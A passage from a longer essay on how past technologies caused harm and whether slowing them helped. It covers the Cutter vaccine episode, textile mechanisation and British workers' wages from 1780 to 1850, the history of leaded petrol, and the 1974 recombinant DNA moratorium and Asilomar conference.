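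The Public Health Service blamed some of its difficulties on the "unprecedented rapidity" with which the vaccine had gone from experiment to mass production. Keeping the trial's rule of three laboratories in April would have delayed the first injections, probably by some weeks, but might have caught Cutter's bad batches and prevented the episode. A delay with the same tests and incomplete records would have achieved much less.

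Haste also damaged trust. Roos, writing for History.com, says the incident undermined public faith in the vaccine, and *Vaccine Hesitancy* traces some later distrust of drug companies to it, although polio's decline made people more willing to accept vaccines. Parents who distrust a vaccine may refuse it for their children, so officials who wanted to protect as many children as possible had good reason to stop for a few weeks and find the fault.

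## Textile machinery and British workers, 1780 to 1850

The machines that spun and wove cotton in Britain's Industrial Revolution hurt people even though they worked as intended, because they made cloth with far less labour. The harm from the Cutter vaccine, by contrast, came from a manufacturing fault that investigators traced within weeks. Britain eventually became much richer, but historians still dispute how long ordinary workers waited for a share of the gains and why they finally got it. They agree that handloom weavers, who had once earned two or three times a labourer's wage, fell into poverty.

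### The loss of hand spinning

Spinners turn raw cotton, wool or flax into yarn, and weavers turn the yarn into cloth. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton by hand took more than 50,000 hours in the early eighteenth century, according to Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024). Samuel Crompton's spinning mule cut this to 2,000 hours around 1780, and power-assisted mules cut it to 300 by about 1795. Cotton grew from about 1% of the British economy in the early 1780s to 7–8% thirty years later, when it made up more than 40% of exports.

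Before the machines came, spinning at home was probably the largest source of work outside farming. Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, estimates that it employed about 700,000 people around 1770, or 8% of the population. Nearly all were women, who often spun in the months when farms had no work for them. The new textile factories employed less than 1% of the population in 1851, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

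Britain kept no unemployment statistics, so Schneider collected more than 200 written accounts of the work available to women. In 1834, 1,563 parishes answered questions for an official inquiry into poor relief. In 34% of them women had little or irregular work, and in 14% they had none. Schneider also compared places that appear both in this survey and in a traveller's reports from around 1770. Women spun in more than 40% of these places around 1770 and in none by 1834. By then women had little or irregular work in half of the places, up from only one.

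Other things had changed in sixty years. The population had grown much larger, and threshing machines had taken away winter farm work. But several parishes blamed the loss of spinning without being asked about it. Their replies count against the common view, which Acemoglu and Johnson largely share, that a boom in weaving soon gave displaced spinners work. Many families in Lancashire did switch to weaving, but that was little help to labourers' wives in Cotswold villages who had spun wool for blanket makers.

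### The rise and fall of the handloom weaver

Cheap yarn at first made weavers prosperous by increasing demand for weaving. Around 1770 a weaver near Manchester earned about 70% of a building labourer's wage. Allen (2017) calculates in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* that from 1793 to 1817 weavers earned on average 93% more than they would have at that ratio. Allen argues that this prosperity led to the trade's destruction by making a machine worth developing. The first commercially successful power loom worked at only about half the speed of a good hand weaver, but it could compete because hand weavers had become so expensive. If weavers had still earned the old ratio, a power loom would have needed to be twice as fast to compete, a speed engineers did not reach until around 1820.

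The table combines Allen's figures for looms and weavers with the weekly pay that Acemoglu and Johnson report, in old pence (240 to the pound).

| Year | Weekly pay of a handloom weaver | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Cotton cloth woven by power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 240d | 184,000 | Hundreds | 0% |
| 1820 | 99d | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% |
| 1830 (pay), 1832 (the rest) | 75d | 227,000 | 100,000 | 55% |

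Several independent sources show the same collapse in weavers' earnings. Individual earnings varied widely because weavers worked by the piece, and some of the evidence comes from men who were petitioning Parliament for help. A parliamentary committee worked out how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly income would buy. The average of the four amounts fell from 281 lb in 1797–1804 to 103 lb in 1818–1825.

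Power looms probably did not cause most of the early fall in handloom weavers' pay. They wove only a tenth of the cloth in 1820, when pay had already dropped by 59%. Competition among hand weavers probably explains part of the fall, since weaving was easy to learn and needed little money to start, and 56,000 more people were doing it than in 1806. The power loom then removed any chance that pay would recover. By the mid-1820s, one boy minding two power looms could weave up to fifteen times as much as a man at home, and by 1850 only 43,000 handloom weavers were left.

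Many weavers stayed in the trade for years after it stopped paying. Some disliked factory discipline, but Lancashire also had little other work. Power-loom factories employed only about 11,000 weavers in 1820 and preferred women and children, who cost less and were easier to control. Factory work did not pay well either. The average weekly wage in cotton factories rose from 121d to 124d between 1806 and 1820, but fell by about 10% after adjusting for prices.

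Factory owners often made large profits, and buyers of cotton cloth, many of them abroad, gained too. The harm also reached beyond Britain, since the mills increasingly used American cotton, most of it grown by enslaved people. The American crop rose from 2 million pounds in 1791 to 182 million in 1821, and planters forced enslaved people to move across the Deep South to grow it.

### What the Luddites wanted

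In March 1811 armed workers smashed knitting machines, called frames, in a workshop at Arnold, near Nottingham. Attacks in the name of an imaginary "General Ludd" then spread to the woollen mills of Yorkshire and the cotton mills around Manchester.

The Nottingham Luddites were knitters who earned their living on frames, not enemies of all machinery as people remember them. They objected to wide frames, which employers used to make cheap fabric that was cut up and sewn into shoddy stockings. They also objected to employers who hired workers without an apprenticeship, and they wanted better pay. A month before the Arnold attack, knitters had disabled wide frames just by removing some of the wires. A letter Randall quotes in *Engines of Mischief* combines a threat to burn workplaces with a demand for better pay for those who worked the machines. History Today's *Yorkshire’s Luddites* points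 out that the cloth trade had been adopting new machines since the watermill in the thirteenth century.

Some Luddites wanted to get rid of a technology altogether. In a letter reproduced in Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*, one gave a factory owner seven days to remove his dressing machines and vowed to destroy "Both Dressing Machines and Steam Looms". A dressing machine stiffened the yarn with flour before weaving, so that one worker could mind two looms. Allen calculates that the early power loom could not have undercut hand weavers without the dressing machine.

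The government responded by sending about 13,000 troops, according to EBSCO, and Parliament passed the Frame Breaking Act of 1812, which made machine breaking punishable by death, according to History of Information's *The Ludd Machine-Breaking Riots Occur*. Magistrates also used spies, and a speaker in Parliament complained that some of them had incited the crimes they reported. The authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813 and transported others to the colonies, according to The National Archives' *Record revealed*. The main wave of attacks had ended by then, partly because of the repression and partly because trade had improved, though isolated attacks continued until 1816. The Luddites did not stop the spread of power looms, whose number in Britain rose almost sixfold between 1813 and 1820.

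### Engels' pause

The weavers' losses could have been an exception while most British workers were doing better. To find out, economic historians compare output per worker with the real wage, which is average pay divided by the cost of a typical working-class basket of food, rent, fuel and clothing. If pay rises by 50% and the cost of the basket rises by 40%, the real wage rises by only about 7% (1.5 ÷ 1.4).

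In *Engels’ pause*, Allen (2009) found that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who in 1845 accused industrialists of growing rich on the misery of wage earners. The wage figures came from the economic historian Charles Feinstein. According to Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, Feinstein concluded that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s, after allowing for unemployment, family size and the costs of town life.

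Later work has made the gap smaller. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, corrected the output figure and compared several estimates of wages:

| Measure | Growth, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen's original figure | 46% |
| Output per worker, corrected by Crafts | 38–39% |
| Real wages, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages, Feinstein's pay with Allen's prices | 18% |
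| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Clark | 46.5% |

If Gregory Clark's estimate is right, there was no pause over the whole period, and workers gained more than the growth in output. The difference comes largely from his price index. Allen replies that Clark improved some parts of Feinstein's index but made others worse, and that an index using the best of both is much closer to Feinstein's. Crafts also sees no good reason to prefer the more optimistic wage data. Even the optimists put the gains fairly late. Clark (2005), in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004*, found no trend in builders' real wages before 1800, and his figures show that wages across the economy rose little until well into the 1810s. The evidence for a pause of at least a generation therefore looks secure, but whether it lasted sixty years depends on the choice of price index.

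It is less clear that employers kept what workers failed to gain. Suppose that a machine doubles each mill worker's output, competition halves the price of cloth, and money wages and the price of bread stay the same. The workers can buy no more bread, the owner takes in no more money per worker, and the people who buy the cloth get the whole benefit. Crafts thinks something like this happened, since export prices fell by about 44% relative to import prices between 1801 and 1840. In these estimates, labour's share of national income rose from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, and profits' share also grew, at the expense of landowners' rents. Allen's later estimates put labour's share at 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846.

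Comparing wages with output also does not show how wages would have changed without the machines. Britain's population grew three times as fast between 1770 and 1820 as it had in the previous seventy years. Crafts estimates that in earlier times this growth would have cut real wages by about 25%. Instead they rose by about 12%, which Crafts calls a good outcome in the circumstances. Machinery may have prevented a fall in the average worker's wages, though hand spinners and weavers bore much of the harm it caused.

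### Life in the towns

Wage figures don't measure what happened to people's health. Manchester's population quadrupled between 1801 and 1851, and builders did not provide enough sewers or clean water. In parts of the city, 33 privies served more than 7,000 people. Cholera, typhoid and tuberculosis spread, and Acemoglu and Johnson report that death rates in the textile towns rose from the 1820s. A worker who moved to a mill town for a slightly higher wage might have been worse off.

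ITIF, a think tank that promotes innovation, disputes this gloomy picture in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*. It cites a study that found large material gains after 1820, even after accounting for health and the environment. That finding depends on the monetary value assigned to years of life lost, and it concerns the average worker. Towns could have built sewers sooner, so overcrowding was not an inevitable result of spinning machines, but the factories drew people in faster than the towns prepared for them.

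### Why wages finally rose

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in their book *Power and Progress* and in a 2024 paper that higher productivity does not automatically raise wages. They use the example of David Ricardo, a founder of modern economics, who told Parliament in 1819 that "machinery did not lessen the demand for labor." Ricardo changed his mind in print in 1821, probably influenced by the weavers' distress.

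Their argument depends on the difference between average and marginal productivity. If ten people in a workshop make 100 shirts a day, and a machine then lets two people make the same 100, the average rises from 10 shirts per worker to 50. But a third worker might add almost nothing, because the machine does most of the work. Employers decide whom to hire and what to pay by what one more worker would add, so automation can raise the average while reducing the demand for workers. Automation helps workers if sales grow so much that employers need more people for the remaining work, as happened to weavers when machines first made yarn cheap. It helps more reliably if new technology also creates new tasks for people, as the railways and heavy industry did in repair, design and clerical work.

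Acemoglu and Johnson add that workers also need the power to claim a share of the gains. Fewer than 10% of British men could vote before 1832, and the law stopped workers from bargaining together. They draw on the historian E.P. Thompson, who emphasised that weavers had set their own hours at home but submitted to long hours and close supervision in the mills. In their account, conditions improved from about 1850, as new tasks multiplied, more men gained the vote, unions grew stronger and factories could no longer employ very young children.

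Allen's 2009 explanation does not depend on any of these political changes. New machines greatly increased the need for capital, including mills, equipment, and houses and streets for the mill workers. Employers could not easily substitute workers for capital. Allen estimated that a 10% change in the relative cost of workers and capital changed the ratio in which employers used them by only about 2%. Capital was therefore scarce, and profits rose while wages stagnated. But owners saved about a fifth of their profits, while workers on average saved nothing, so higher profits financed more investment. Investment grew from about 6% of national income in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s. By the middle of the century there was enough capital for the new technology, and wages began to rise along with productivity.

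Allen tested this with a mathematical model of the economy. The model used the actual division of income between workers, landowners and capitalists in 1770 and 1860, but not in the years between, and it still reproduced the timing of the change. When Allen removed population growth from the model, the pause disappeared, because the country no longer had to house and equip so many extra workers.

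Unions and the vote are unlikely to have started the rise in real wages. Economic historians widely agree that real wages were growing steadily by the late 1830s. Most working men still could not vote then, and unions did not gain full legal recognition until 1871, according to Marxists Internet Archive's *The Luddites and the Combination Acts*. Political change might better explain why real wages grew faster than output between 1860 and 1900, or why working conditions improved. A law that keeps children out of a mill or shortens the working day can improve a family's life without raising its weekly pay.

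The new-tasks explanation fits the dates better, since railway building took off in the 1830s. The lower middle class, which included office workers and shopkeepers, also grew from 8.6% of families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846, so new kinds of work were spreading even during the pause. In a 2017 paper, Allen suggests that new, highly productive jobs were the immediate cause of the later rise in wages, which brings the two explanations closer together.

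Allen's model explains a large shift of income from workers to capitalists, but the newer estimates suggest that there may have been no such shift. If so, the model's success at matching the older figures is weaker evidence that capital accumulation helped wages to grow, although it could still have done so. A better test would compare places that had similar machines and investment but different voting and union laws, because in Britain as a whole all of these were changing at once.

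### A working lifetime

Someone who took up weaving at 20 in 1805, when weekly pay peaked at 276d, was 45 when it fell to 75d in 1830. That weaver would have been 65 in 1850, when the average worker's real wage was about a third higher than in 1820. The weaver's grandchildren might live much better because of the machines, but their gains did not make up for the weaver's lost pay.

How quickly a trade changes affects whether its existing workers suffer like this. English bootmaking mechanised in the second half of the nineteenth century, and Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026) quotes the economic historian Hillary Vipond's findings from 170 million census records. About 152,000 craft jobs disappeared and 144,000 new jobs appeared, yet machines rarely displaced existing bootmakers. The old trade shrank mainly because young men stopped entering it.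 In a thesis of the same name, Vipond (2024) concludes that when firms adopt machines slowly, experienced workers can earn a living from the remaining demand for their skills while newcomers look for work elsewhere.

Cotton weaving went from 10% to 95% mechanised in 25 years. A slower change might have let more weavers finish their working lives in the trade, although it would not have prevented the fall in pay before 1820. Bootmakers had an easier time than weavers, but speed was not the only reason, because the Victorian economy also offered young people more alternatives.

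The government had other ways to protect the weavers besides slowing the machines. One pamphlet had proposed a tax on spinning machines as early as 1780, and the revenue could have supported the people they displaced. If Allen is right, though, a heavy tax on profits would also have reduced the investment that later raised wages, so the weavers' grandchildren would have borne part of the cost of helping them. Parliament could also have helped workers sooner by letting them bargain and vote, without holding back the machines, if Acemoglu and Johnson are right.

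## Leaded petrol

Most of the people harmed by leaded petrol never knew it, unlike the handloom weavers, who could see their pay falling. The lead did its damage slowly, and the effect on any one person was usually too small to notice. Doctors warned of this before the fuel was common, and in 1925 its American makers stopped selling it while scientists investigated. The scientists found too little evidence of harm to justify a ban, and the fuel went back on sale in 1926. Algeria, the last country to give it up, did not do so until 2021.

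### A cure for engine knock

If the mixture of fuel and air in a petrol engine explodes too early, the engine makes a knocking noise, wastes fuel and may suffer damage, as Sutton explains in *Thomas Midgley and the toxic legacy of leaded fuel*. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley's team at General Motors found that adding two to four grams of tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, to a gallon of petrol stopped the knock. Carmakers could then build engines that compressed the fuel more and got more power from it.

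Lead cost only about a cent a gallon, but it was not the only remedy for engine knock. According to *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005), petrol containing 10–20% ethyl alcohol resisted knock just as well, and some oil companies sold blends with benzene. Midgley wrote in 1922 that engineers had known about both for some time. But in April 1925, when leaded petrol was under attack, he told the American Chemical Society that tetraethyl lead was the only material available. Five months later, Frank Howard of Standard Oil, a partner in the leaded petrol business, privately told General Motors that benzene blends were as good as leaded petrol or better. Kovarik thinks the companies preferred lead because it was more profitable. Midgley had calculated in 1923 that it could earn them about $36 million a year.

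The alternatives had drawbacks. Benzene is harmful, and alcohol had to make up a tenth or more of the fuel, so a national switch would have required a great deal of distilling. But the price might have been bearable. The Ford Motor Company reported that alcohol cost 10 to 20 cents a gallon to make. A gallon of 10% blend would therefore have contained one to two cents' worth of alcohol and a tenth less petrol.

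### What was known about lead

People had known since Roman times that lead was poisonous. Alice Hamilton, a doctor, had found more than 500 cases of lead poisoning in a study of Illinois workers. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust from exhausts would probably hang low over busy streets.

*A 'Gift of God'?*, by Rosner and Markowitz, describes the service's response. One official proposed experiments, but the director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year, and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. He suggested relying on the industry for data. When the Surgeon General asked the makers about safety, Midgley replied that "no actual experimental data has been taken", but that the average street would probably be almost free of lead. The fuel went on sale in February 1923.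 A year's delay would have done little harm at that point, because no driver yet depended on the fuel.

General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. By August 1924 the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive, had asked for and received the right to approve the bureau's findings before publication.

### The suspension of 1925

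In October 1924, lead poisoning killed five of the 49 workers making the additive at Standard Oil's plant at Bayway, New Jersey, and caused tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms in 35 others. Reporters soon found that men had also died at plants in Dayton, Ohio, and Deepwater, New Jersey, although the counts vary. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded petrol. The Bureau of Mines released its report on animal tests the day after the fifth death at Bayway, and judged the danger of lead building up in the streets to be remote. Hamilton and others criticised the tests, partly because the bureau had kept the animals' cages well ventilated.

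The makers stopped distributing the additive on 5 May 1925, according to the US Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926). On 20 May the Surgeon General held a conference of industry, labour and public health experts in Washington. Howard called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and said it would save petroleum and was essential to industrial progress. Hamilton accepted that a company might control lead inside a factory, but asked how anyone could control it across a whole country. Many of the health officials present thought it unfair to ban the fuel without proof that it hurt the public. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, thought its makers should have to prove it harmless before selling it.

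The conference asked for a committee of seven medical and scientific experts, funded only with public money, to report by January. The conference did not examine alternatives to lead. According to a newspaper account that Kovarik quotes, the organisers had planned to hear from people with rival additives, but decided at the last minute that this was outside the conference's scope.

The committee's investigators examined 252 men in Ohio, where some garages still had stocks of leaded petrol. They gave each man a random number, so that later examiners would not know which fuel he used. They measured the lead in the men's stools and looked for stippling, dark specks in red blood cells that can indicate that the body is absorbing lead.

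| Group | Men | Signs of lead in stools and blood |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers using ordinary petrol | 36 | Slight |
| Drivers using leaded petrol | 77 | Practically the same |
| Garage and petrol workers, ordinary petrol | 21 | Somewhat greater |
| Garage and petrol workers, leaded petrol | 57 | Greater again, but no clear symptoms |
| Factory workers exposed to lead dust | 61 | Much greater, with symptoms of poisoning |

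In January 1926 the committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds" for prohibiting leaded petrol, provided that governments regulated it properly. It noted that the men it had studied had used the fuel for only about two years, and warned that wider use might create new dangers and that storing even a little lead in the body might eventually cause disease. It said the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged Congress to pay for more research. But the fuel returned to sale that year without a public programme to continue the research.

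### Why the study could not find slow harm

The committee's fairly careful study was reasonable evidence that leaded petrol did not quickly make drivers ill. But it included no children, who turned out to be the most vulnerable, and it was too early to measure the effects of universal use. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes Henderson's prediction in April 1925 that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed.

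The comparison between drivers was also weak because both groups worked in Dayton, where a man whose own car used ordinary petrol still breathed the exhaust of other people's cars. If leaded exhaust was affecting the whole town, the comparison would have missed much of the effect. The investigators also found lead in laboratory staff who had no known exposure, and the committee suggested that such amounts might be normal. According to LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead*, no test for lead in blood was available.

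Nobody tested the men's intelligence, and the study was probably too small to have detected a modest loss even if someone had. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so the average scores of random groups of 77 and 36 people will differ by three points or more about a third of the time. A longer study of the same men would not have solved this problem. The committee would have needed to follow large numbers of children, or to keep leaded petrol off the market while engineers improved the alternatives. One member, Charles-Edward Winslow of Yale, recommended an intensive search for less poisonous additives, but nobody acted on his recommendation.

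The industry paid for most of the research over the next forty years. Robert Kehoe, who ran much of it, was the Ethyl Corporation's medical director as well as a professor at the University of Cincinnati. He argued that people had always had lead in their bodies, that the body could cope with it, and that it did no harm below a threshold. He put the threshold at 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood (µg/dL) for adults and 60 for children. Because there was hardly any independent research, few people could discover Kehoe's mistakes.

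### Patterson and Needleman

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came across lead pollution by accident while trying to work out the age of the Earth. He was measuring the lead that uranium produces as it decays in meteorites, but lead from the air, clothing and his own hair kept contaminating his samples. Once he had learned to keep it out, he realised that earlier scientists had mistaken modern pollution for the natural level of lead. In 1965 he reported that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times the natural amount of lead. Ice cores and deep-sea sediments later confirmed that far more lead had settled since the Industrial Revolution than before it.

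This undermined Kehoe's claim that the lead in people's bodies was natural. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* estimates that people before industry had about 0.016 µg/dL of lead in their blood. In the late 1970s, 99.8% of young American children had more than 5 µg/dL, over 300 times that estimate. Someone still had to show that ordinary exposure hurt people, because an unnatural level of lead isn't necessarily harmful.

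Herbert Needleman, a child psychiatrist, measured children's past exposure to lead by collecting their milk teeth, which record it better than blood does. His team gathered teeth from about 2,500 schoolchildren, none of them obviously ill from lead. The results, published in 1979, showed that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on IQ and language tests and behaved worse in class, according to *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children*. The researchers adjusted for family circumstances, because poor children often live in more polluted places and do worse at school, and the difference remained. Studies in many other places found the same.

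In 1982 a scientist who worked with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating data, which led to an inquiry. A law firm that represented Ethyl prompted another in 1991. Both inquiries cleared his work. Officials cut the blood lead level they considered excessive in children from 60 µg/dL before 1970 to 10 µg/dL in 1991. *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* (Lanphear et al., 2005) combined data from several countries and found no safe threshold, with lower IQ even in children whose blood lead had never reached 7.5 µg/dL.

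### The phase-out

The United States began removing lead from petrol before Needleman published these results, partly to protect catalytic converters. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required cars to emit 90% less of three other pollutants, and carmakers planned to meet the limits with these converters, which clean exhaust gases by passing them over platinum. Lead ruins the platinum, so General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, now needed unleaded fuel.

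Health was also a motive. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, Bridbord and Hanson (2009) recall drafting the health-based limit on lead that the Environmental Protection Agency issued in December 1973. Ethyl sued, and in 1974 a three-judge panel threw out the limit as arbitrary. The full court reversed the panel in 1976, holding that the law was precautionary and did not require the agency to prove actual harm before acting. This was close to the rule Henderson had wanted fifty years earlier.

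American petrol contained an average of 2.2 grams of lead a gallon in 1973. The Environmental Protection Agency lowered the limit in steps to 0.1 grams in 1986, and leaded fuel for road vehicles was banned in 1996. The average blood lead of young children fell from 16.5 µg/dL in the mid-1970s to 3.6 µg/dL by 1996. After Shanghai began phasing out leaded petrol in 1997, the share of its children with blood lead above 10 µg/dL dropped from 57.8% to 25.7% in a year, according to *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy*.

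Other countries took much longer. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Leaded Gasoline Use in Vehicles Has Now Officially Ended Worldwide*, 117 countries still allowed the fuel less than twenty years before Algeria used up its last stocks. Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

### How much intelligence Americans lost

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points. They used a national health survey that measured the blood lead of 11,616 young children between 1976 and 2016. No such data existed for earlier years, so they estimated children's blood lead back to 1940 from sales of leaded petrol, using the relationship between the two from 1976 to 1993.

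They then sorted people into seven bands by their estimated blood lead in childhood and gave each band an average IQ loss, based on the work of Lanphear and colleagues. A band of a million people with an average loss of three points, for example, would add three million points to the total. The assumed loss per microgram is greatest at low levels.

The total is equal to an average loss of 2.6 IQ points per American. People born from 1966 to 1970 lost the most, an average of 5.9 points. A person would hardly notice such a loss, but if everyone in a group with an average IQ of 100 lost 5.9 points, the share scoring below 70, a common marker of intellectual disability, would rise from about 2.3% to 5.4%. In the late 1970s, Black children aged three to five had more lead in their blood than white children, an average of 20.8 µg/dL compared with 14.9.

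The published total, 824,097,690, is much less exact than it looks. The researchers gave margins of error for the number of people exposed, but none for the IQ loss. People born from 1966 to 1970 were young children before the survey began, so even their blood lead levels are predictions. The total also depends heavily on the assumed link between lead and IQ. The researchers' figures imply a loss of 7.4 points for children above 30 µg/dL, whereas a study cited in *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK* found a loss that large by 10 µg/dL.

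The survey measured lead in children's blood from every source, including paint and water pipes, not just petrol. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* attributes all 824 million lost IQ points to leaded petrol. This overstates what McFarland and colleagues found, although they consider petrol the main source from the 1940s to the late 1980s. They think their method probably understates the IQ loss, because a single blood test misses much of a child's exposure over time. They also left out anyone born before 1940. The exact number is therefore doubtful, but the loss was clearly large.

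Lead harmed people's hearts as well as their IQ. A 1985 government study estimated that lead-related heart disease had killed up to 5,000 Americans a year before the phase-out, according to Type Investigations (2000). Removing lead from petrol could not undo the damage to people who had grown up with it.

### Were cars still worth having?

People could have had cars without leaded petrol, so the benefits of cars do not justify the lead, even though they may well have far outweighed its harm. Suppose that cars running on another fuel bring a country 100 units of benefit. Leaded petrol raises the benefit to 103, because engines run a little better, but does 20 units of harm. The country then gains 83 units from cars, which is much better than having no cars but 17 units less than it would have gained without lead.

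The choice was harder in the 1920s than it looks now. Refiners had not yet developed some of the methods that later made good unleaded petrol cheap, and lead helped carmakers build more powerful engines. By 1996 the World Bank estimated that the health savings from removing lead were worth more than ten times the cost, but that ratio may not have held in 1926. Still, drivers in the 1920s could already buy petrol that resisted knock without lead. Cars would have kept most of their usefulness with somewhat weaker engines or slightly more expensive fuel.

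Drivers had little reason to demand a change, because they enjoyed a smoother engine and shared the lead exposure with everyone near the road. The brand name "Ethyl" also did not mention lead, and neither did a 1927 magazine advertisement that Rosner and Markowitz reproduce.

The harmful part of leaded petrol was an additive, which regulators could remove without giving up petrol or cars. The American limits cut the lead in each gallon by about 95% and left people free to drive. Slowing the spread of cars would have been a poor way to deal with the lead, because halving the number of cars would have cut it by only about half and taken away much useful transport. Some technologies cannot be separated from their harm in this way. Power looms ruined handloom weavers because they needed less labour, which was also why they made cloth cheaper.

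## Two technologies that were slowed: genetic engineering and nuclear power

The makers of leaded petrol stopped selling it for about a year in 1925, which was too short for scientists to find the harm it did slowly. Biologists later slowed genetic engineering, and governments slowed nuclear power, with very different results. Biologists paused some genetic experiments in 1974, resumed most of them the next year under safety rules, and learned that the danger was small. Germany closed its nuclear power stations after an accident in Japan and burned more coal than it otherwise would have. The extra pollution has probably killed thousands of people.

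### The letter of July 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining genes from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was one of the first to make it, using a virus that causes tumours in animals. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, his colleague Robert Pollack worried that the tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that biologists grow in laboratories and that also lives in the human gut. Berg could not be sure his staff were safe, so he put off further experiments. By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where it worked and replicated along with the bacterium.

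Berg, Baltimore, Boyer, Cohen and seven others then asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment for a while, in a letter to *Science* on 26 July 1974 titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. One kind would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The signatories asked colleagues to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria, but did not ask them to stop.

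Berg and colleagues acknowledged in the letter that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that waiting would postpone some worthwhile experiments and perhaps end them. They proposed that the pause last until researchers had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, to oversee experiments on the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the next year.

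Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine.

### Asilomar and the rules that followed

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, with lawyers to advise them and 16 journalists watching. Most of the scientists were eager to resume their research. Alexander Capron, a legal scholar who took part, told Michigan Public (2025) that worries about danger had prompted the meeting, but participants talked mainly about how thrilling the research would be.

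After four days they agreed, though not unanimously, that most experiments should go ahead with precautions that matched the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* describes four levels:

| Risk | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
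| Low | Putting DNA from cold-blooded animals into bacteria | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes sprays |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals or birds into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Some experiments that might make a disease-causing microbe more dangerous | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of waste and exhaust air, thoroughly tested weakened bacteria |

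The participants still ruled out a few experiments, including any that used toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes. They expected to revise all these judgements and wrote that protection should be strictest at the start and change as knowledge improved.

The weakened bacteria mattered most because they could not live outside the laboratory and so would be much less dangerous if they escaped, whereas airlocks and gloves only made an escape less likely. The NIH's July 1976 guidelines turned this into a measurable standard. For the middle grade of biological safety, researchers had to use a strain of *E. coli* in which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside. The top grade also required feeding the bacteria to animals to confirm that they were safe.

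Members of Congress proposed legal controls, but none became law. The NIH could still enforce its guidelines on most laboratories by withholding their funding. The guidelines included a procedure for revising them, and within a few years experience showed that the dangers were minimal. The NIH relaxed the rules in stages from the late 1970s.

### How much time the pause cost

The moratorium lasted seven months, from the letter to the end of the conference. Some experiments waited longer because the Asilomar rules required weakened bacteria that nobody had finished making. A fairer estimate of their delay is almost exactly two years, from the letter to the NIH guidelines. A few laboratories probably waited even longer for approved strains or a suitable building.

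The first major medical product was human insulin made by engineered bacteria, which American regulators approved in 1982, eight years after the letter. Without the two-year delay, it would have arrived in 1980 at the earliest. The actual delay to insulin was probably shorter, because chemists, manufacturers and doctors had much other work to do and the Asilomar rules were lenient towards purified DNA with a known and harmless function. Most people with diabetes already had insulin from pigs and cattle, so few would have died for lack of the new kind.

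The feared microbes never appeared, but the scientists could not have known in 1974 that they wouldn't, and a pause of a few months was worth it to avoid even a slight chance of a new infectious disease. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, tells people who use insulin to be grateful for Asilomar as well as for genetic engineering. The National Library of Medicine credits the scientists' caution with calming the public, and common rules with helping the work move forward. That is harder to confirm, because the conference was followed by angry hearings and town meetings, and nobody knows whether the public would have been angrier without it or would have paid less attention.

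### What the scientists left out

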